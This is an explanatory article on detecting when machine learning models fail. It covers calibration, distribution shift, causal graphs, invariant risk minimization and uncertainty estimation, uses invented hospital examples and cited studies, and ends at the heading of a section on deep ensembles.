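# Detecting when machine learning models will fail: causal reasoning and uncertainty estimation

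## What it means for a model to fail and for a prediction to be trusted

Failure detection in machine learning means judging when a model's output is likely to be wrong, ideally before anyone acts on it. A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing by hand. They supply past cases with the correct answers (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. The finished model returns an output for every input of the right format. Because its mistakes have the same form as its correct answers, researchers call them silent failures.

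Two kinds of methods address the problem. Causal reasoning uses assumptions about how the data are generated to predict which changes will make a model fail. Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a measure of how far to trust it. Separate research communities developed the work on uncertainty, which led to much of the confusion over terms. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) counted four research fields that all aim to catch a classifier's errors, each with its own tests.

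### From an input to a probability

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class from the pixels. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 84.4%, can serve as a confidence score. A confidence score is any number that should be higher when a prediction is more likely to be right.

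*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) interprets a classifier's predicted probability as the likelihood that the prediction is correct. Softmax doesn't guarantee this, since it makes the probabilities of the available classes add up to 100% whatever the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat-dog classifier may therefore label an airplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

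Developers measure how well a model works on test data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. A hypothetical hospital model uses the records of patients admitted with chest infections to predict whether each will need intensive care within two days. Its predictions are correct for 920 of 1,000 test patients, an accuracy of 92%. If next year's patients are random draws from the same distribution as the test patients, sampling theory gives an expected accuracy of roughly 90% to 94% on them.

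Without that condition, test error no longer predicts performance, and outputs can be arbitrarily bad, according to *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018). Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training data but significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

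### Three questions with different answers

Someone who relies on the hospital model might want to know whether this one prediction is right, whether this patient is unlike those in the training data, or whether the model's average accuracy has fallen. These questions are easy to confuse. Suppose the model assesses three patients, predicting "yes" when the probability it assigns exceeds 50%.

A 60-year-old woman with an ordinary record arrives in March. The training data contain hundreds of patients like her. The model gives her an 8% risk of needing intensive care and predicts "no", but by the next morning she is in intensive care. A 15-year-old boy arrives the same week because the children's ward is full. The training data contain nobody under 18, yet the model gives him a 3% risk, and he goes home without needing intensive care. In June the hospital opens a new unit and starts sending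 milder cases to intensive care. The patients have the same ages and blood results as before, but "no" is now wrong for many of them, and accuracy drops to 80%. The model is still right about the rest, including a man with an unremarkable record who recovers on the ward.

| Patient | Is this prediction right? | Is this input unlike the training data? | Has average accuracy fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
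| Woman, March | No | No | No |
| Boy, March | Yes | Yes | No |
| Man, June | Yes | No | Yes |

The same thing happens with real images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that correctly classified 93.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. As they brightened the images in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images become out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A monitor that rejected everything from the first step onwards would discard mostly correct answers, and it would still accept the unaltered images that the network gets wrong. A set of images could be defined unambiguously as OOD when accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit, but, as Guérin and colleagues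 note, that definition cannot be applied to a single image.

An unfamiliar input guarantees an error only when it belongs to none of the classes the model can choose from, like the airplane. Otherwise, unfamiliarity is only evidence of an error. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, while *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats OOD detection and failure prediction as complementary tasks. A doctor about to act needs to know whether the prediction is right. Unfamiliarity is still worth measuring because the input is available at the time of the decision and the correct answer usually is not.

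### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Write *X* for the input and *Y* for the correct label. The joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) factors into P(*X*)P(*Y*|*X*) or into P(*Y*)P(*X*|*Y*), and the standard names depend on which factor moves. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, set out the scheme for medicine. Applied to the invented hospital, it gives:

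- Covariate shift: P(*X*) changes and P(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. The hospital begins to serve a retirement town, so its patients are older, but a patient with a given record has the same risk as before.
- Label shift: P(*Y*) changes and P(*X*|*Y*) stays the same. In a bad influenza winter 20% of patients need intensive care instead of 10%, and those who need it arrive with the same signs as ever.
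- Concept shift: P(*Y*|*X*) changes. The new unit opens, and the same record now leads to a different outcome.

A shift does not always make a model less accurate. If students replaced the retired patients, and most of the students clearly did not need intensive care, accuracy would probably rise.

Butler and colleagues consider most shifts in healthcare to be of mixed type, and they warn that the statistical labels do not identify the cause. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try the standard correction of reweighting the data, but it has little effect. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. Telling such cases apart requires knowledge of how the data arise, which analysts can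 represent as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of an event, 80% have the event. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states the condition for a yes-or-no outcome as E[*Y* | *p*(*X*) = *v*] = *v* for every value *v* that the predictor *p* produces. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, and that day's weather cannot show which forecaster was better. Unlike a yes-or-no prediction, a probability strictly between 0 and 100% cannot be shown right or wrong by a single outcome.

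Discrimination is how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the score's scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model predicts risks of 70% and 30% for two patients who needed intensive care, and 50% and 10% for two who did not. There are four ways to pair a patient who needed care with one who did not, and the patient who needed care has the higher risk in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Depending on the study, a positive case may be a patient with a disease, an incorrect prediction or an OOD input, and a high AUROC for one is no evidence of a high AUROC for another.

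A model can be perfectly calibrated and useless. If 10% of the hospital's patients need intensive care, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is calibrated, because 10% of the patients given that figure do need it. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves the general version. Such a model has an AUROC of 0.5. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain with one who is slightly miscalibrated but gives almost exactly 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones. The second would be more useful to anyone planning a day outdoors. On the calibration measures that *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reviews, always giving the base rate produces an error no higher than that of honest, informative forecasts, and sometimes a much lower one, so a developer who optimises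 calibration alone has a reason to discard information.

A model can also rank patients correctly but misestimate their risks. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* describes a model that predicts a 7% risk for a high-risk patient and 1% for a low-risk patient when the observed frequencies are 70% and 10%. Errors like this change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that researchers had validated on 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But if treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

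Label shift can make a model miscalibrated without reducing its discrimination. In the influenza winter, the odds that a patient needs intensive care rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds rise by the same factor, so a patient to whom a previously calibrated model gives a 30% risk now has a true risk of about 49%. Every stated risk is too low, but the ranking of patients and the AUROC are unchanged, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would miss the problem.

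### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is. Two patients with identical records can fare differently, for example, and more records of the same kind would not reveal in advance which of them will deteriorate. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could reduce. The model may be unreliable for pregnant patients, for instance, because the training data contained only six of them. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler, whose readings stay noisy however often one measures the table, and epistemic uncertainty with a training set of one cat and 100 dogs, where more photographs of cats would help.

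The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the information available. A coin toss looks like pure chance to anyone who doesn't know the coin's full physical state, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that this uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that, in practice, measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. For example, a new blood test might distinguish two patients whose records looked identical.

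Researchers do not agree on the definitions either. Suppose the evidence has narrowed the candidates to two models that are each completely certain and contradict each other. *Position* (2025) shows that epistemic uncertainty is then high if defined as disagreement, but close to zero if defined by how many candidate models remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two words cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. They instead measure uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. This gives the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, when the loss is logarithmic. The old terms are still useful for judging roughly whether collecting more cases would help or whether the hospital needs a new measurement or a human decision.

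### What counts as a failure

Saria and Subbaswamy borrow from reliability engineering, in which a system is reliable when it performs as intended within specified limits. Someone therefore has to specify what is intended, and accuracy is a poor way to do it. A model that predicted "no" for every patient in the invented hospital would be 90% accurate but miss everyone who needed intensive care.

A better definition takes into account the consequences of each kind of error. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who needs it and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. For a patient with probability *p* of needing treatment, treatment is worthwhile on average when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. By using a 50% cut-off, the hospital in effect assumed that the two errors are equally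 bad.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing every estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, but it would steer even women at extreme risk away from the more extensive operation. A common risk threshold for that operation is 10%, which accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a woman with an estimated risk of 20% would be advised to have the larger operation under some of these thresholds but not others. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value makes a model useful in itself, because AUROC does not account for the consequences of wrong decisions.

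*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) counts a wrong output as a safety failure only if later steps in the system don't compensate for it enough to rule out an unsafe action. For example, if a nurse re-examines every patient each evening, some of the model's misses do no harm.

A deployment can also meet its target while the model does poorly on a subgroup. If dialysis patients make up 5% of admissions and the model is right for 60% of them, 93.7% accuracy on everyone else still gives 92% overall. Saria and Subbaswamy recommend measuring performance separately on the subpopulations of interest. Even a model that does well in every subgroup will be wrong about some individuals, and high average accuracy does not help the woman in March if she is one of them.

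Detecting failures takes several kinds of work, roughly in this order. Before release, developers anticipate which changes could break the model. They estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and check those estimates against outcomes. They decide when the model should abstain, that is, withhold a prediction and hand the case to a person or a fallback. Then they test the whole system on cases chosen to expose its weaknesses. Once it is in use, they monitor it, because patients, policies and equipment keep changing.

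## Using causal assumptions to predict which changes will break a model

Whether a distribution shift harms a model depends on which features the model relies on. A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data through a relation that may not hold elsewhere. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the available cases and minimizes the average error. This encourages the model to use any feature that lowers the error, including shortcuts, regardless of why the feature predicts the label.

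*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares tumour detectors trained on two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue: stained sections, and infrared images, which carry more chemical information. Test accuracy was 76.4% for the infrared models and 83.9% for the stained-tissue models. Retraining without any spatial detail lowered the stained-tissue models' accuracy by more than 20 points and the infrared models' by less than half a point. The infrared models had relied mainly on colour (the chemical signal) and hardly at all on texture. What they learned from spatial detail did not improve their accuracy on new patients. Without the stained images for comparison, their test accuracy would have looked acceptable and hidden this problem.

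An invented example shows how a shortcut can reduce a model's accuracy. A hospital trains a model on chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a certain disease. A clinical sign in the lungs is present in 75% of the patients with the disease and absent in 75% of those without, so it is right 75% of the time. A marker in the corner of the film is right 80% of the time, because staff add it when they use the portable scanner, which they mostly keep for the sickest patients. Given the patient's true condition, the sign and the marker err independently. A second hospital then adopts the model, but its staff use the portable scanner for other reasons, and the marker is right only 40% of the time there.

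| Features used | Accuracy at the first hospital | Accuracy at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 80% | 40% |
| Sign only | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 80% | 40% |

Giving the model both features does not protect it. When they disagree, the marker's odds of 4:1 outweigh the sign's 3:1, so the model always makes the same prediction as it would from the marker alone. The model is also overconfident at the second hospital. When the two features agree, it combines the odds into 12:1 and assigns its prediction a probability of 92%, but only 67% of these predictions are correct.

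### From a graph to the relations that survive

A developer could have foreseen this failure without any data from the second hospital by drawing a causal graph of how the data arose. In Butler and colleagues' notation, an arrow from *A* to *B* means that forcing *A* to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change how likely *B* is. The graph should also include unmeasured variables. The developer then adds a square node, called the shift variable, to represent the environment, such as the hospital, year or policy, and draws an arrow from it to every variable whose mechanism may differ between environments.

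The X-ray graph has three arrows: disease → sign, disease → marker and hospital → marker. The missing arrows matter just as much. By leaving out hospital → sign, for instance, the developer assumes that the disease produces the sign in the same way at every hospital.

Association travels along a graph's paths in either direction unless something blocks it. In a chain (*A* → *B* → *C*) or a fork (*A* ← *B* → *C*), conditioning on *B*, that is, taking its value as known, blocks the path. In a collider (*A* → *B* ← *C*), the path is blocked unless one conditions on *B* or on one of its effects. For example, a marker on a film is stronger evidence about the patient if one also knows that this hospital rarely uses markers.

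*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) states that if a set of features blocks every path between the shift variable and the label in the causal graph, then the probability of the label given those features is the same in both environments. In the X-ray graph, the only path from hospital to disease runs through the marker, which is a collider. A model that uses only the sign leaves this path blocked, so P(disease | sign) is the same at both hospitals. A model that uses the marker opens the path, even if it also uses the sign. This assumes that the disease is equally common at both hospitals. Otherwise there is also an arrow from hospital to disease, and no set of features can block it.

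If a path is open, the relation may change, but it won't necessarily. The developer has to know something about how hospitals work, because data from the first hospital can't show which arrows leave the shift variable, however much of it there is.

Butler and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia within two years. Its inputs could include a blood or spinal-fluid biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a model trained there would associate a prescription with imminent severe dementia. At a clinic that prescribes it early, the same model would wrongly predict severe dementia for many patients. In the graph, clinic policy and the underlying neurodegeneration both point to the prescription, which makes it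 a collider like the X-ray marker. No arrow runs from clinic policy to the biomarker, so a model that uses only the biomarker should also work at other clinics.

### Causes, effects and selected cases

Some models predict an effect from its causes, such as future lung cancer from smoking. Here P(*Y*|*X*) describes the mechanism that produces the label, and it stays the same when the mix of patients changes. In anti-causal prediction, a model predicts a cause from its effects, such as pneumonia from a cough and an X-ray. The stable mechanism is then P(*X*|*Y*), the way the disease produces symptoms, and P(*Y*|*X*) depends on both this mechanism and how common the disease is.

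Which changes will break a model depends on whether it predicts causes from effects or effects from causes. If pneumonia becomes more common, an anti-causal model that predicts it from symptoms will need its probabilities corrected, but the symptoms are as informative as before. If a new treatment suppresses coughing in patients with pneumonia, coughing is no longer a reliable sign of the disease. A model that predicts an effect from its causes still works when the mix of inputs changes, but it fails when the inputs start to affect the outcome differently, as when the hospital in the earlier example opened a new unit and changed who received intensive care.

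A feature can also predict a label without either causing the other, because an unobserved common cause influences both. This is called confounding. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of online reviews. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book reviews also get more "helpful" votes, then positive reviews will tend to get more "helpful" votes even if tone has no effect on the votes. This correlation between tone and votes changes when the share of book reviews changes.

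Under selection, the link arises from how cases enter the data. Butler and colleagues describe a hospital that admits patients for either heart failure or severe asthma, which are independent in the general population. Suppose each condition affects 10% of people, and the hospital admits everyone who has at least one. Among its patients, only 10% of those with asthma have heart failure, but all of those without asthma do, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk of heart failure for patients with asthma, as if asthma protected against it, and would make errors at a hospital with broader admission criteria.

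If selection created the link, analysts can recreate the mix of the general population by weighting each patient by one over the probability that someone with the same conditions is admitted. This requires data on people the hospital turned away, and weighting cannot correct for a group that the hospital never admits. If confounding created the link, analysts need to measure the common cause or something closely related to it.

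### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Causal features have a mathematical guarantee in their favour. A label's causal parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Suppose the model observes all of them, no hidden variable confounds their relation to the label, and the mechanism that produces the label from them stays fixed. Interventions may change the features in any way and to any extent. Let 𝒬 be the set of all distributions that such interventions can produce, and ℓ the loss. Then the parameters that describe the causal mechanism satisfy

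θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(*Y*, *f*_θ(*X*))].

The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error, as a simple example shows. Let *Y* = 2*X* + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The predictor 2*X* has an expected squared error of 1 whatever happens to *X*. Suppose another predictor, 2*X* + 0.1*W*, puts a small weight on a non-causal feature *W*. An intervention that sets *W* to 1,000 raises its expected squared error to 10,001, and larger values raise it without limit. A slightly wrong coefficient on *X* also makes the error unbounded, because an intervention can set *X* to an extreme value.

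The guarantee covers only the worst case, and obtaining it can require discarding useful information. Neither feature of the X-ray model is a cause of the disease. If interventions could change both, the only safe model would ignore the X-rays and give every patient a 50% risk. The sign-only model does better because the developer assumed that only the marker's mechanism would change. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) describes the general trade-off between using invariant features, which gives robustness but may sacrifice information, and using all features, which risks unbounded error.

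*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from such results, arguing that any algorithm with a guarantee on new distributions must encode causal structure. But the proof assumes that an invariant feature must be causal. The clinical sign is a counterexample, because it is an effect of the disease and yet has the same relation to the disease at both hospitals.

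### Learning invariance from several environments

When the causal graph is unknown, data from several environments can partly replace it. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests every subset of the features. A subset passes if the label's relation to it is the same in all training environments, and ICP returns the features that belong to every passing subset. Under ICP's assumptions, each returned feature is a causal parent of the label, and if the environments are diverse enough, ICP finds all the parents. Kostin and colleagues note that in practice it often returns no features. For example, if the label is equally common in every environment and no environment disturbs it, the empty subset passes, so no feature belongs to every passing subset.

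Testing every subset is impractical for images or text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which dates from 2019, learns a representation of the input instead. It looks for a representation Φ on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) works through a regression in which the only invariant predictor is also the causal one. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so researchers use an approximation called IRMv1, which minimizes

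Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} *R*ᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ].

*R*ᵉ is the error in environment *e*. The second term measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by some number *w* other than 1 would reduce that error, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose the X-ray marker is right 90% of the time at one training hospital and 70% at another. A marker-only model fitted to both will be underconfident at the first and overconfident at the second, so rescaling would reduce the error at each and the penalty is positive. The sign is right 75% of the time at both hospitals, so a model that uses only the sign incurs no penalty. If the marker were right 80% of the time at both, however, a marker-only model would also incur no penalty, and IRM could not detect the shortcut.

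IRM works well when researchers build the environments to expose the shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three text datasets in three ways: the label produced the shortcut, a confounder linked the two, or selection linked them. The shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews where the label produced the shortcut, ERM was right 11.7% of the time and IRM 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRM did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse than ERM.

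Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a shortcut that was already present in the data. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of professions apart in real biographies, where gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, and then reversed the link. Average accuracy over ten pairs was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM, but for attorneys and paralegals IRM reached only 47.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. λ is also hard to choose. On film reviews with the names of well-known actors inserted as shortcuts, raising λ from 10 to 100 made the model much less sensitive to the names but reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 70.4%, below ERM's 73.9%. All these experiments favour IRM because they trained only the last layer of a language model and used a complete or deliberate reversal of the shortcut.

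IRM has performed less well in other studies. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that it gains little over ERM on naturally occurring data, and that its performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the shortcut is. In clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods of this type clearly improved on ERM only when the spurious link was extreme and then flipped, and even then they performed far worse than a model that ignored the shortcut. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) cites theoretical work in which IRM's success depends on the number of environments and the dimension of the spurious features.

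The choice of environments explains much of this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factor. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this with coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicted the label with a strength of +90% in one environment, +80% in a second and −90% in a third, where the relationship was reversed. Standard methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding an environment at +70% left a large gap in performance, but adding one at −80% nearly closed it. *Spawrious* (2023) observes that many benchmarks contain no such reversal. A poor result for IRM on those benchmarks therefore does not show how it would perform under the shifts it was designed for.

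### Counterfactual stress tests

A developer with data from only one environment can still test for a suspected shortcut by changing that feature in the input and checking whether the prediction changes. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score. Veitch and colleagues call this property counterfactual invariance. Let *Z* be the factor that should not affect the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be the input as it would have been with *Z* set to *z*. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*.

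For text it is often hard to produce the altered versions. Changing a name is simple, but rewriting a long review with the opposite tone and nothing else different is not. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that an invariant predictor must meet on ordinary data, and these depend on the causal structure:

- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, predictions must be independent of *Z* among cases with the same label. For films with the same true rating, a model must give comedies and romances the same distribution of predictions.
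- If the text causes the label and a confounder links the label to *Z*, predictions must be independent of *Z* overall.
- If the text causes the label and the link comes purely from selection, predictions must again be independent of *Z* among cases with the same label.

During training, a penalty can push the model towards the right condition, but one based on the wrong causal direction can do harm. In one experiment, researchers altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that they carried information about the rating, then reversed the alteration in the test. The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best and made the model less accurate. In another experiment, with real differences in tone, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in adjectives than it was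 with no penalty.

Passing these tests is also related to how well a model performs under shift. If the causal relations and the frequency of each label stay the same, and only the confounding or selection changes, then the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on the new data. When the text causes the label, this result needs further conditions, including that the link to *Z* is purely spurious. A non-invariant predictor may still do better, because requiring invariance can exclude information that would be useful everywhere. In the experiments, an ordinary model for predicting helpful votes did worse than chance once the link between tone and votes reversed strongly enough, while models with the matching penalty degraded less.

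The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can meet them and still change its answer when someone edits a particular review. A stress test covers only the factors someone thought to vary, so a developer who never suspected the X-ray marker would not have tested it.

### All features against causal features on 16 datasets

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the case for causal features on 16 tabular classification tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divided naturally into domains, so they could train models on some domains and test them on others.

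The researchers sorted each task's features using published research, government sources and a doctor's advice. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The larger "arguably causal" group also included features that both influence the target and are influenced by it, and features whose influence was plausible but uncertain. They labelled features anti-causal if the target almost certainly influences them. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features were causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking). Seventeen were at least arguably causal, including obesity and diet, which a diagnosis can also change. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

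Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models across 16 tasks. In every task, models that used all the features had the best accuracy (up to error bars), both in the training domains and in the new ones. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

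In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in new domains when models used all features than when they used only causal ones. The causal features had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority label. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them.

Methods designed to find invariant relations did not help. IRM and four related methods did not improve on standard models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough domains to run them. ICP returned causal parents in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a consequence.

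Some features may have been sorted incorrectly, so the researchers also removed and added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. None of the resulting sets clearly beat the full set except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether students answer a question correctly. There, dropping the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in new domains, although that skill is surely a cause of answering correctly.

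### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt accept the invariance theorem but challenge the belief that its assumptions hold in data of this kind. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined which assumptions had failed in three of the tasks where causal features had lost by the most: income, public health insurance and voting. Many features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, showed large concept shifts between domains, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Either the features were misclassified or unmeasured variables confounded the relations, and in both cases the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

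Machlanski and colleagues then simulated data in which the non-causal links could reverse. They generated outcomes as

*y* = *ax* + *s* **b**ᵀ**r** + noise,

where *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a set of non-causal features and *s* controls their link to *y*. They trained with *s* = 1. When the test data also had *s* = 1, the model with all features won, and when *s* was −1 the model with only *x* won. Simple algebra gives the crossover. If *x* and **r** are independent with mean zero, and *v* is the variance of **b**ᵀ**r**, then the all-features model has an error of (1 − *s*)²*v* beyond the noise and the causal model has *s*²*v*. The causal model is better only when *s* is below one half. The non-causal links have to lose more than half their strength before dropping them pays.

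The simulation shows what would follow from a reversal, but not how often reversals occur. In the 16 tasks, they evidently did not occur on a scale that mattered. The reply explains the result, but it identifies the shifted features using data from both domains, and a developer choosing features before release does not have both. So for ordinary tabular data, Nastl and Hardt's practical finding that keeping only the features experts consider causal is a poor default still holds. It does not cover cases like the X-ray marker, where someone has a specific reason to expect a link to break.

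Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the same result to hidden confounding. In a task that predicts who receives food stamps, state economic policy may affect both household income and who gets the benefit, but the data doesn't include it. When policy differs between states, the relationship between income and receiving food stamps changes, even though income is a cause. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by acting as a proxy for the missing variable. In simulated data, adding such proxies reduced both the prediction error and the measured concept shift.

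The real-data evidence for this account is less direct. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift at once in eight of the benchmark datasets, which hidden confounding would produce, but so could other mechanisms. Their accuracy figures also suggest that the strictly causal sets were too small. With XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features, so nearly all the gain came from the arguably causal ones. A simple neural network was slightly less accurate with all features (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%).

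Causal knowledge may be more useful for guiding which features to build than for deciding which to exclude. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that estimates an approximate causal graph and uses it to choose new features, without forcing the model to discard everything else. On US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, a competing method that built features from correlations alone did worse than using the raw data.

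### Choosing features for a particular deployment

A few labelled cases from the new environment make it easier to choose a model. Kostin and colleagues consider the case where a developer has plenty of data from the old environment and a small labelled sample from the new one. The developer uses whatever is known of the causal graph to list the feature sets that might be invariant, trains a model on each set with the old data, and adds a model that uses all the features. The developer then uses the new sample to choose between these models.

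For linear regression, they prove that causal knowledge helps if the candidates' errors in the new environment differ by more than roughly log(*M*)/*n*, where *M* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of new labelled cases. When the differences are smaller, no algorithm can reliably take advantage of the better candidate. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful for large shifts, which produce large differences. The X-ray models are easy to separate because, among 40 labelled patients at the second hospital, the marker-only model would be right for about 16 and the sign-only model for about 30.

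Butler and colleagues' framework lists steps a team can follow before any such sample exists. The team first specifies the prediction target, the inputs and the environments where the model will run. It then draws the graph with its shift variables, checks whether the stable features carry enough information to be useful, and chooses a remedy. One of their examples closely resembles the X-ray marker. Dermatologists draw on the skin around suspicious moles, and their habits differ between clinics, so a model that learns to associate ink with melanoma will fail where doctors mark more or fewer moles. The team can edit the markings out of the training images, or train on images from clinics with different habits and penalize reliance on the ink.

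Butler and colleagues offer this as a way of thinking and do not measure whether it helps teams build better models. They also warn that real causal graphs are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in staffing, workflow or policy targets may be impossible to draw in one. They do not recommend dropping every unstable feature. If prescribing habits differ only slightly between clinics, the dementia model may do better with donepezil than without it, and the team can vary those habits in a stress test to find how large a difference would make dropping it the better choice. For the X-ray model, cropping out the marker lowers accuracy by five points at the first hospital but raises it wherever the marker is right less than 75% of the time.

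## Producing an uncertainty estimate for a single prediction

Developers can use a causal graph to see that a model may fail at a second hospital, but not to identify which future patients the model will get wrong, which requires a score for each prediction. They can get this score from the model they already have, by comparing the outputs of several models, or by training a second model to predict the first one's errors.

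### The model's own probability

A classifier's top softmax probability can serve as a confidence score with no extra computation. It typically fails by being too high on unusual inputs, as when a cat-dog classifier confidently labels an airplane a cat. The network extrapolates on inputs far from its training data, and its output alone doesn't show how differently an equally good network would have extrapolated. A regressor (a model that predicts a number, such as days in hospital) has no such score unless developers train it to output a variance as well.

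### Deep ensembles

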